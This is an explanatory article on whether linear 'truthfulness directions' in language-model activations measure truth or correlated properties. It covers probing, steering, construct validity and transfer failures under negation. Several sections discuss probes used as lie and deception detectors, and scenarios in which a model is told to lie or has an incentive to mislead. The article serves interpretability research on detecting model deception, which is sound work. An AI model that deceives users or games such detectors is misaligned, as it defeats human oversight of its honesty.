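# Do truthfulness directions in language models measure and steer truthfulness, or something correlated with it?

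## What is a truthfulness direction, and how is it found and steered?

A truthfulness direction is a vector, computed from a language model's internal activity, along which true and false statements (or honest and dishonest answers) tend to fall on opposite sides. Researchers find one by running the model on examples of both kinds and comparing the resulting activity. A new statement's position along the vector gives a score that can be used to detect lies. Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing what it writes by adding a multiple of the vector to its internal state while it runs. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used steering to get more truthful answers from a model without retraining it. Both uses assume that the vector tracks truthfulness rather than another property that correlated with it in the examples.

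### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds that result to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

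An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A property corresponds to a direction in that space if changing the property moves the point roughly the same distance in the same direction, whatever else the text is about. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a truth direction could emerge without anyone designing it. They trained a one-layer toy model on text that groups true statements with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so telling the two kinds apart helps to predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

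### A direction from four sentences

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." To find out where in the model to look, they asked Llama-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then replaced single activations with those from a second run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Some of these swaps pushed the answer from FALSE toward TRUE. Swaps at the city's name had this effect, as expected, but so did swaps at the end of the sentence, where the words no longer differ. The activation over the closing full stop therefore carries information about the statement as a whole, and they collected that activation.

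Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and four statements gave the invented values below. The last column shows each activation minus the average of all four, (5, 3), which centers the points on zero.

| Statement | Label | Activation at the full stop | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (8, 5) | (3, 2) |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) |
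| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (6, 5) | (1, 2) |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (2, 1) | (−3, −2) |

The centred true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the difference of means, (2, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the direction (1, 0). To score a new statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", we take its activation at the full stop, say (3, 2), and subtract the same (5, 3) to get (−2, −1). Projecting this onto the direction gives (−2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = −2. The score is negative, so the statement is classed as false.

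A direction can be evaluated by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The four original statements score 3 for Tokyo, 1 for Hanoi, −1 for Toronto and −3 for Chicago. There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in all of them except Toronto and Hanoi, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the direction still separates them perfectly, but with the labels reversed. In some early layers, Poulis and colleagues' probe for plain city statements scores close to 0 on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. AUROC is convenient for comparing directions because it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", but it doesn't determine where a lie detector should set that cut-off.

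### Why a trained probe can point elsewhere

Many researchers train a probe instead of subtracting averages. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations, usually fitted by logistic regression. The regression fits weights w so that σ(w·h) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, where h is the centred activation and σ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The weights then serve as the truth direction.

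On the four city statements, logistic regression returns (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). Both true statements score 1 along that axis and both false ones score −1, so the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1.

The cause is a second property in the table, whether the city is a capital. Each centred activation equals t·(1, 0) + c·(1, 1), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is 2 for a capital city and −2 for any other. Being a capital is unrelated to truth here, but its axis is not perpendicular to the truth axis, so it adds noise to any score taken along (1, 0). Hanoi therefore outranks Toronto because Hanoi is a capital. The direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), which removes the noise. Logistic regression finds this direction because it is fitted to separate true statements from false ones, even though truth itself lies along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark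 point out this weakness with a similar hypothetical. It requires only two properties whose axes are not at right angles, and can occur without any misleading correlation in the data.

The two answers are the ends of a continuum of directions, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026) write as w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how widely activations spread within each class, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ disregards more of that spread. In the city example, the direction is along (1, −1) for a tiny λ, (2, −1) for a λ equal to the average spread per dimension, and (1, 0) for a huge λ.

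### Steering

The basic steering formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation the model would have had, v is the direction and h′ is the activation that the remaining layers receive instead. The weights of the model stay as they were.

The size of the number α sets how far the activation is pushed. A positive α pushes it toward the "true" side, a negative α pushes it toward the "false" side, and an α of zero leaves it unchanged. Activations differ in scale between models, so α needs a unit. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a push large enough to overwhelm the Llama model's activations would barely change the Gemma model's. They therefore express α as a fraction of the activation's length, while Li and colleagues measure it in standard deviations along the direction.

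Steering at one layer can affect only the computation that comes after it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that it steers a large model at layer 40 because half the network still lies ahead. A direction found at one layer also may not suit another. Methods differ in which tokens they steer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) shows by contrasting two well-known ones. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between one pair of prompts and adds it at a single token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs and adds the result at every token the model generates.

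The choice between a difference of means and a probe matters more for steering than for detection. The activation for Hanoi is (1, 2). Adding twice the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0), gives (3, 2), which is the activation for Tokyo, so the statement is now represented as true and the city is still represented as a capital. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 1), which is also on the true side, but c in the formula above has dropped from 2 to 1. The probe's direction changes both truth and capital status because (1, −1) is two steps of truth minus one step of "capital".

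Real models show a gap of this kind. Marks and Tegmark added directions learned from statements about cities to a model's activations while it judged false translations of Spanish words. They measured the shift on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. In the larger Llama-2-70B, they were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions in three newer models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared them at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. The best probes on their continuum ranked held-out examples with an AUROC of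 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness they moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. A high detection score is therefore poor evidence that a direction steers behaviour well.

### The honesty recipe

The city recipe uses sentences that differ in truth and gives the model no instructions about how to behave. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) instead built an honesty direction by using only true statements and varying the instruction. They presented each statement as the model's own words twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a dishonest" in place of "an honest". They recorded the activation at each token of the statement and subtracted one version from the other. Then they applied principal component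 analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, to the differences. They call the leading axis the reading vector. For steering on TruthfulQA, they used a similar method that contrasted "Give a truthful answer" with "Give an untruthful answer".

Suppose an activation contains t·u for the truth of the statement and s·w for the instruction, where t and s are each 1 or −1 and u and w are two directions. The city contrast flips t and keeps s the same, so the subtraction leaves 2u. The honesty contrast keeps t at 1 and flips s, so the subtraction leaves 2w. Neither procedure requires u and w to point the same way, so the two contrasts can find different directions.

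Zou and colleagues report that their vector identifies, with over 90% accuracy, which of the two instructions preceded a held-out statement. This figure measures how well the vector recognises instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about later lie detectors built from instruction pairs, which learn whether the instruction was deceptive. Obedience and honesty also have identical labels throughout the training data because every statement is true, so the text after the "honest" instruction obeys it and the text after the "dishonest" instruction does not. Zou and colleagues also applied the vector to scenes with no such instruction, in which the model had a reason to lie, and its readings differed clearly between an honest and a dishonest reply. This is encouraging, but two illustrative scenes cannot separate honesty from obedience.

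### Truth, correctness, honesty and deception

The two recipes aim at different properties, and everyday speech uses "truthful" for at least four. Truth is agreement between a statement and the facts, regardless of who makes the statement. Correctness is agreement between the model's own answer and a reference answer. Honesty is agreement between what the model says and what it believes. Whether models have beliefs is contentious, so a workable substitute is the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. Deceptive intent is the aim of leaving someone with a false belief.

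Consider a model whose default belief is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. (It is Canberra.)

| Situation | Answer | True? | Correct? | Honest? | Deceptive intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an ordinary question | Sydney | no | no | yes | no |
| The same, but the answer key wrongly lists Sydney | Sydney | no | yes | yes | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer as a joke | Canberra | yes | yes | no | no |
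| The model has an incentive to mislead the user | Canberra | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each pair of the four properties differs in at least one row. A perfect detector of false statements would flag the honest mistake in the top row but not the attempted deception in the bottom row. Marks and Tegmark therefore study only whether statements are factual, and set aside correct question-answering, deception and compliance. They count it as compliance when a model told to answer incorrectly replies "Paris is in Egypt."

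### From "separates these labels" to "represents truthfulness"

An experiment of this kind directly shows only that a direction separates a particular set of labels. Calling it a "truthfulness direction" is a stronger claim, because any property that lines up with the labels could explain the result equally well. In the city statements, the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to a sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85, so a direction that tracked only how probable the text is would do well on them. Marks and Tegmark guarded against this by adding negated sentences, where the correlation is −0.63 because a likely next word can make the sentence false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in".

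Near-perfect separation by a probe can mean less than it appears to, as *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a linear probe distinguished the two copies' activations with an AUROC above 0.9997. In those four, the probe also worked on a second set of exam questions, but it fell to near chance when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions.

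The wording of the contrasting prompts can also shape the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means directions for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, using many phrasings around identical tasks. Directions from the same phrasing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles), while directions from different phrasings had a similarity of only 0.37. Noël did not measure truthfulness directions, but researchers construct them in the same way.

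If a direction represents truthfulness, its score should change when only truthfulness changes, and stay the same when wording, topic, confidence or instructions change but truthfulness does not. This should hold for cases outside the training set.

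## What would show that a direction measures truthfulness?

Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests. Nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly, so there is no answer key for checking an anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to validate such a test anyway. They call the hidden attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as measurements of that attribute. Researchers who study truth directions can look up whether Tokyo is in Japan, but they can't look up what a model believes or whether it is being honest.

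### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the same news. To decide, they work out what else each explanation predicts. Anxious people should seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks, and in the example the test correlates with these at 0.45 and 0.55. Ambitious students should stand out in their career aims, but the test is almost unrelated to those, so it is fairly safe to reject the ambition explanation.

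They call such a web of expectations a nomological network, and hold that a construct gets its meaning from its place in one. A small network for a truth direction might include the expectations that the score falls when the word "not" makes a true statement false, and that it stays the same when the statement is paraphrased or the prompt tells the model to lie about it. Both should hold for arithmetic as well as geography. An honesty direction needs a different network, in which a sincere mistake scores high. No direction can satisfy both networks, so researchers have to decide which property they mean before they test for it.

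When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theoretical network behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it. If a direction scores false negated statements as truer than true ones, for example, it may track something other than truth, the model may not yet have computed how "not" changes the sentence's meaning at that layer, or the researchers may have collected the activation at the wrong token. Even when predictions succeed, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", though successful predictions about very different situations support it more than predictions about similar ones.

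A direction that tracks a model's beliefs should disagree with the truth labels wherever the model is mistaken, so agreement with the labels can be too high. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests: an item that correlated at 0.95 with the age of schoolchildren would be suspect, because intelligence and age are different things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most probes ignore the difference between what is true and what a model believes. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no view on it. They therefore added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found across 16 models that activations carry a signal for such statements that is distinct from both true and false. A probe with only two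 classes has no class for these statements and may confidently classify them as true or false. A theory of the model's beliefs should predict that they get neither a high score nor a low one.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom later proposed a causal account of validity, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models, since interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. Freiesleben prefers nomological networks because they give a term like "reasoning" a meaning without assuming that the model contains a corresponding thing. This argument concerns benchmarks, which record only a model's outputs. Researchers studying a direction can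 also change the activation along it and observe the effect, so they can test part of the causal claim directly.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this programme into a procedure. They argue that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two tests may agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method, for example if both are questionnaires that people tend to answer with "yes". To distinguish these explanations, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores.

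Suppose the traits are truth and confidence, where confidence means how sure the model is of its own verdict on a statement, whether that verdict is "true" or "false". Researchers present 500 statements to the model using two methods. In the first, the model reads the statement. In the second, the statement appears as the model's own reply, after a prompt that tells it to lie or to be honest. For each method, they train one probe for truth and one for confidence, so every statement gets four scores. The correlations below are invented. Those in brackets are reliabilities, the agreement between two repetitions of the same measurement.

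| | Truth, statements | Confidence, statements | Truth, lying | Confidence, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, statements | (0.90) | | | |
| Confidence, statements | 0.40 | (0.85) | | |
| Truth, lying | **0.65** | 0.25 | (0.88) | |
| Confidence, lying | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.35 | (0.84) |

Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to such a matrix. One is that scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero. These correlations, in bold, are 0.65 for truth and 0.60 for confidence, which is evidence of convergent validity.

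The other three criteria concern discriminant validity, a measure's independence from properties it is not meant to measure. The 0.65 for truth should exceed truth's correlations with confidence across methods, which are 0.25 and 0.20. It should also exceed the correlations between truth and confidence within a method, which are 0.40 and 0.35. This second comparison is harder to pass because sharing a method raises the correlations. Confidence also passes both comparisons. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix. Two traits have only one relation, so we can check only that truth and confidence correlate positively everywhere. Adding a third trait, such as topic familiarity, would make this a stronger test.

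Now suppose that the model happened to be surer about the true statements than about the false ones, and that both truth probes learned confidence as a result. The matrix might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Truth, statements | Confidence, statements | Truth, lying | Confidence, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, statements | (0.90) | | | |
| Confidence, statements | 0.80 | (0.85) | | |
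| Truth, lying | **0.70** | 0.72 | (0.88) | |
| Confidence, lying | 0.74 | **0.75** | 0.82 | (0.84) |

The two truth probes agree better than before, at 0.70 instead of 0.65, but this doesn't show that the measure has improved. Each truth probe agrees even more closely with the other method's confidence probe, at 0.72 and 0.74, and most closely with its own method's confidence probe, at 0.80 and 0.82. Convergent validity is high, but discriminant validity has failed because the truth probes agree more with the confidence probes than with each other.

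Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. The test's memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with parts of a general mental alertness test that used a different format were no lower, at 0.29 to 0.40, so the study gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait. Measures of traits in language models can also fail to distinguish one trait from another. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 tests of personality traits in models that simulate users. The correlation for the same trait was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests, but only 68% also passed both comparisons with other traits.

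None of this works unless the methods are truly different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between the most similar methods and validity is agreement between the most different. Agreement between a difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression probe trained on the same statements about cities is closer to reliability. Comparing a probe trained on statements with one trained on lies the model was told to tell is a better test of validity. If those two disagree, one of the probes may be bad, or the model may not represent truth as a single property.

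Discriminant evidence is also never complete, because it covers only the traits that researchers include. A matrix that includes only truth and confidence can't show that the truth probe is independent of answer style. Which traits count as confounders depends on the researcher's purpose. Obedience to instructions, for example, is a confounder in a study of honesty but not in a study of obedience.

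### Equal accuracy, different measures

The usual evidence for a truth direction is its AUROC, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument that even a perfect AUROC cannot settle what a score measures. Let T be the target and N a confounder, each either 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every case with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every case with T = 0 scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive case above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ changes when N changes, even if T stays the same.

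Klein uses three measures to expose the difference. Leakage is how well the score predicts N among cases with the same T. It is the distance between that AUROC and 0.5, averaged over the two values of T, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for T on only those cases in which T and N disagree. Edit sensitivity is the average change in the score when someone edits the text to flip N and leave T alone, divided by the average gap between the two classes of T. Setting α to 0.5 gives these values:

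| | s₁ = T | s₂ = T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for T | 1 | 1 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conflict accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Edit sensitivity | 0 | 0.5 |

Leakage and edit sensitivity reveal the confounder, but conflict accuracy doesn't. A positive case without the confounder scores 1, which is still higher than the 0.5 for a negative case with it. Scores in real data are noisy, and this smaller margin makes mistakes more likely, so conflict accuracy becomes more informative. Klein treats it only as a stress test, since a score of −N would also get perfect conflict accuracy.

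Klein then looked for such differences in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The targets were sentiment and occupation, not truth. One experiment used restaurant reviews, with opinion of the service as the target and opinion of the food as the confounder. Another used biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the confounder. Two more used product reviews, with negative opinion as the target and either negation or first-person wording as the confounder. For each experiment, Klein built 70 ordinary probes, including differences of means and logistic regressions at several layers. In the training data, target and confounder agreed 90% of the time.

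Probes with statistically equivalent accuracy measured different mixtures of properties. In Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 54 to 83% of the way to the opposite class, depending on the probe. Changing only the gender in a biography moved the occupation score by 9 to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Negation had little effect on any of the accurate probes. Accuracy did not reliably predict how sensitive a probe was to these edits, with rank correlations ranging from −0.61 to 0.38 across the experiments. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not help either, because all of the most accurate restaurant probes responded fully when an edit changed the opinion of the service, whether or not they also responded to the food.

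The training data caused most of this. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but when Klein selected training data in which it was correlated with negative reviews, the probes became even more sensitive to it than to negation. When the target and confounder were uncorrelated in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Some of it remained for the restaurant reviews, where the directions for food and service were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83), like the axes for truth and capital cities in the earlier example. Klein also tried projecting the confounder's direction out of the activations before training, and selecting probes by their conflict accuracy. Together, these methods reduced edit sensitivity in every experiment and lowered AUROC by at most 0.007 on average.

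The algebra applies to truth as much as to sentiment, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The edits are also imperfect. Language models wrote most of them, and two other models classified 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion or a fact, or garbled the text. A comparable study of truth would be harder, because a model's confidence is not a phrase in the text that an editor can swap. Researchers would have to compare different statements that are equally true but differ in the model's confidence.

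### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal representation of truth should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Researchers usually test it by scoring a probe on settled facts. This is the most common test of truth directions, but it is weak because a usable dataset needs uncontroversial answers. In such a dataset, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by scientists", so a probe could score well by tracking either of those instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein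 tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts on negated sentences as well. Accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negations.

A direction's readings are coherent if they are logically consistent across negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, "Paris is not in France" should read as false, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Testing this doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent readings can't mark it as both even and odd. However, a direction that tracks another property, such as "most Westerners believe this", could also give coherent readings.

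Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works for every subject. The evidence for it is transfer, or how well a probe trained on one topic or task works on another. A direction fails this standard if its true and false ends swap between subjects, even if its axis stays the same. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the standard partly a matter of convenience, because a model could track truth differently for different subjects and only be harder for people to read.

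A model uses a representation if what it writes depends on it. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. In general, it is hard to predict how the output should change, because honest and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs, but the same change in belief would alter their answers in different ways.

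None of the four standards tests discriminant validity. A direction for "most people believe this" could be accurate on settled facts, coherent and uniform. A model trained to predict human writing could also use it, because it would help with that prediction. So even if a direction met all four standards, researchers would still have to rule out rival explanations one by one, as in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

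### Control tasks, and why decoding does not show use

A probe can also score well because it is good at learning labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this using ELMo, an early language model, and probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

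A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising. A similar control for city statements could give each country a random label. If a probe learned those labels as easily as the true ones, its accuracy on familiar countries would be little evidence that it measures truthfulness.

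*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls are unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's tag. A control can be closer to the real task if it targets a particular confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation transplanted from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat that control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they detect more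 than position.

Selectivity shows that the information comes from the activations rather than from the probe. A probe that measures confidence can also be highly selective, because confidence is in the activations too. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the information, since a probe can find much in the activations that has no effect on the next word.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that correlational measures can miss the side effects of steering. They generated sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive), and extracted features, which are directions that a second network learns from the activations. By correlational measures, most features carried information about only one of the four properties. But when they steered the model along the best feature for one property, others often changed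 too. The standard of use therefore requires interventions that record side effects. Even then, an intervention may produce the intended effect by changing some other property, so a further test is needed to distinguish the intended target from a competing one.

### Rival readings and the cases that separate them

A probe's name doesn't reliably indicate which set of predictions it will satisfy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ most in their training data. Developers present some of them as deception detectors but trained them in a way that suits a lie detector. If every reply in the training data obeys its instructions, the data has the same ambiguity as in the honesty recipe, and more data of the same kind would not help. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probe can then fail even if truth remains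 linearly readable from the activations.

Cases in which truth and a rival property predict different scores can help show which one a direction measures. The table gives one such case for each of the main rivals. In every case the model's belief matches the facts, so a direction for belief should behave like a direction for truth.

| The direction may track | Separating case | If it tracks truth | If it tracks the rival |
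|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A false statement that the model is sure is false, and a true one that it only leans towards | The true statement scores higher | The false statement scores higher |
| Recall of stored knowledge | True and false statements about an invented person, with the facts given in the prompt | True statements score higher | No difference |
| Answer style | A true answer in the style typical of false ones, and a false answer in the style typical of true ones | The true answer scores higher | The false answer scores higher |
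| An accident of the dataset, such as "not" appearing mostly in false statements | A test set in which "not" appears mostly in true statements | AUROC stays well above 0.5 | AUROC falls below 0.5 |
| Obedience to instructions | A true and a false reply to a prompt that asks for a false one | The true, disobedient reply scores higher | The false, obedient reply scores higher |
| Popular opinion | A common misconception that the model knows is false, and a surprising fact that it knows is true | The surprising fact scores higher | The misconception scores higher |

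## Does a direction learned on one task work on another?

Researchers usually test the convergent validity of a truth direction by checking whether it transfers to a dataset with a different topic, wording or format. Published results range from near-perfect transfer to complete reversal. Much of the disagreement depends on which layer researchers probe, how different the tasks are and what score they count as success.

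### Transfer between simple statements

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to test whether probes transfer between topics. Each dataset follows a single template on a single topic, such as cities, Spanish vocabulary or comparisons of two numbers, so statements differ much more between datasets than within them. They trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the rest, including three messier collections assembled by other researchers. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy, whichever of the three training methods was used. The two topics have almost no words in common, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result.

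Transfer improved with model size. In Llama-2-7B, the activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" statements separated into true and false along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite direction. Both kinds separated along the same direction only in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent mostly surface features, while larger models develop abstract concepts that apply across topics.

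### Why "not" can reverse a probe

In the best-known failure of transfer, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the kind of probe Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 did not generalize to negated sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the sentence contains a negation. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. Apart from noise and other properties, the centred activation of a statement is then

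h = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). Four statements then have these activations:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
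| Paris is not in Poland | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A researcher with only the two affirmative statements will find the direction (1, 2) by taking the difference of means. This direction separates those two statements perfectly, but it scores the false negated statement 3 and the true one −3, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0.

With all four statements, the researcher can recover both directions. Multiplying each activation by its τ and averaging gives (1, 0), which is t_G, because the t_P parts cancel. Multiplying by τ·p instead gives (0, 2), which is t_P.

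The example also shows when the failure should occur. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P. Its score is therefore

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the score is positive and the probe transfers. If they are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true statements as false and vice versa.

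In these four statements, τ·p is 1 whenever the city and the country belong together, so t_P could be a direction for whether they belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they call "close association". They also found that probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites, which would be expected if the opposites cancel this feature. For the city statements, most of the gain came from better results on negated translations.

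Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, and used it to build a lie detector. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, the detector scores each activation along a truth direction and along a second direction that distinguishes negated from affirmative sentences. A logistic regression then combines the two scores, so the cut-off between true and false can differ for negated sentences. Bürger and colleagues trained the detector on simple statements and tested it on 52 scenarios in which a Llama 3 model produced lies. In a summary of *Truth is universal*, they report 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for a method that learns from unlabelled pairs of opposite statements. Their conference slides give the detector's accuracy as 93.8%.

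### The balance between the two directions changes with depth

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explains more.

The formula therefore predicts that a probe trained on plain city statements will reverse on negated ones in early layers and transfer well in later ones. The results roughly matched this prediction. From layer 4 onwards, the probe separated true plain city statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated city statements start out opposite, become orthogonal, and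 finally align.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 of their Llama 3 model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth. Their result also means that accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to which layer to use. At layer 5, for example, true and false plain city statements separate almost perfectly, but a probe trained on them there systematically misclassifies negated ones.

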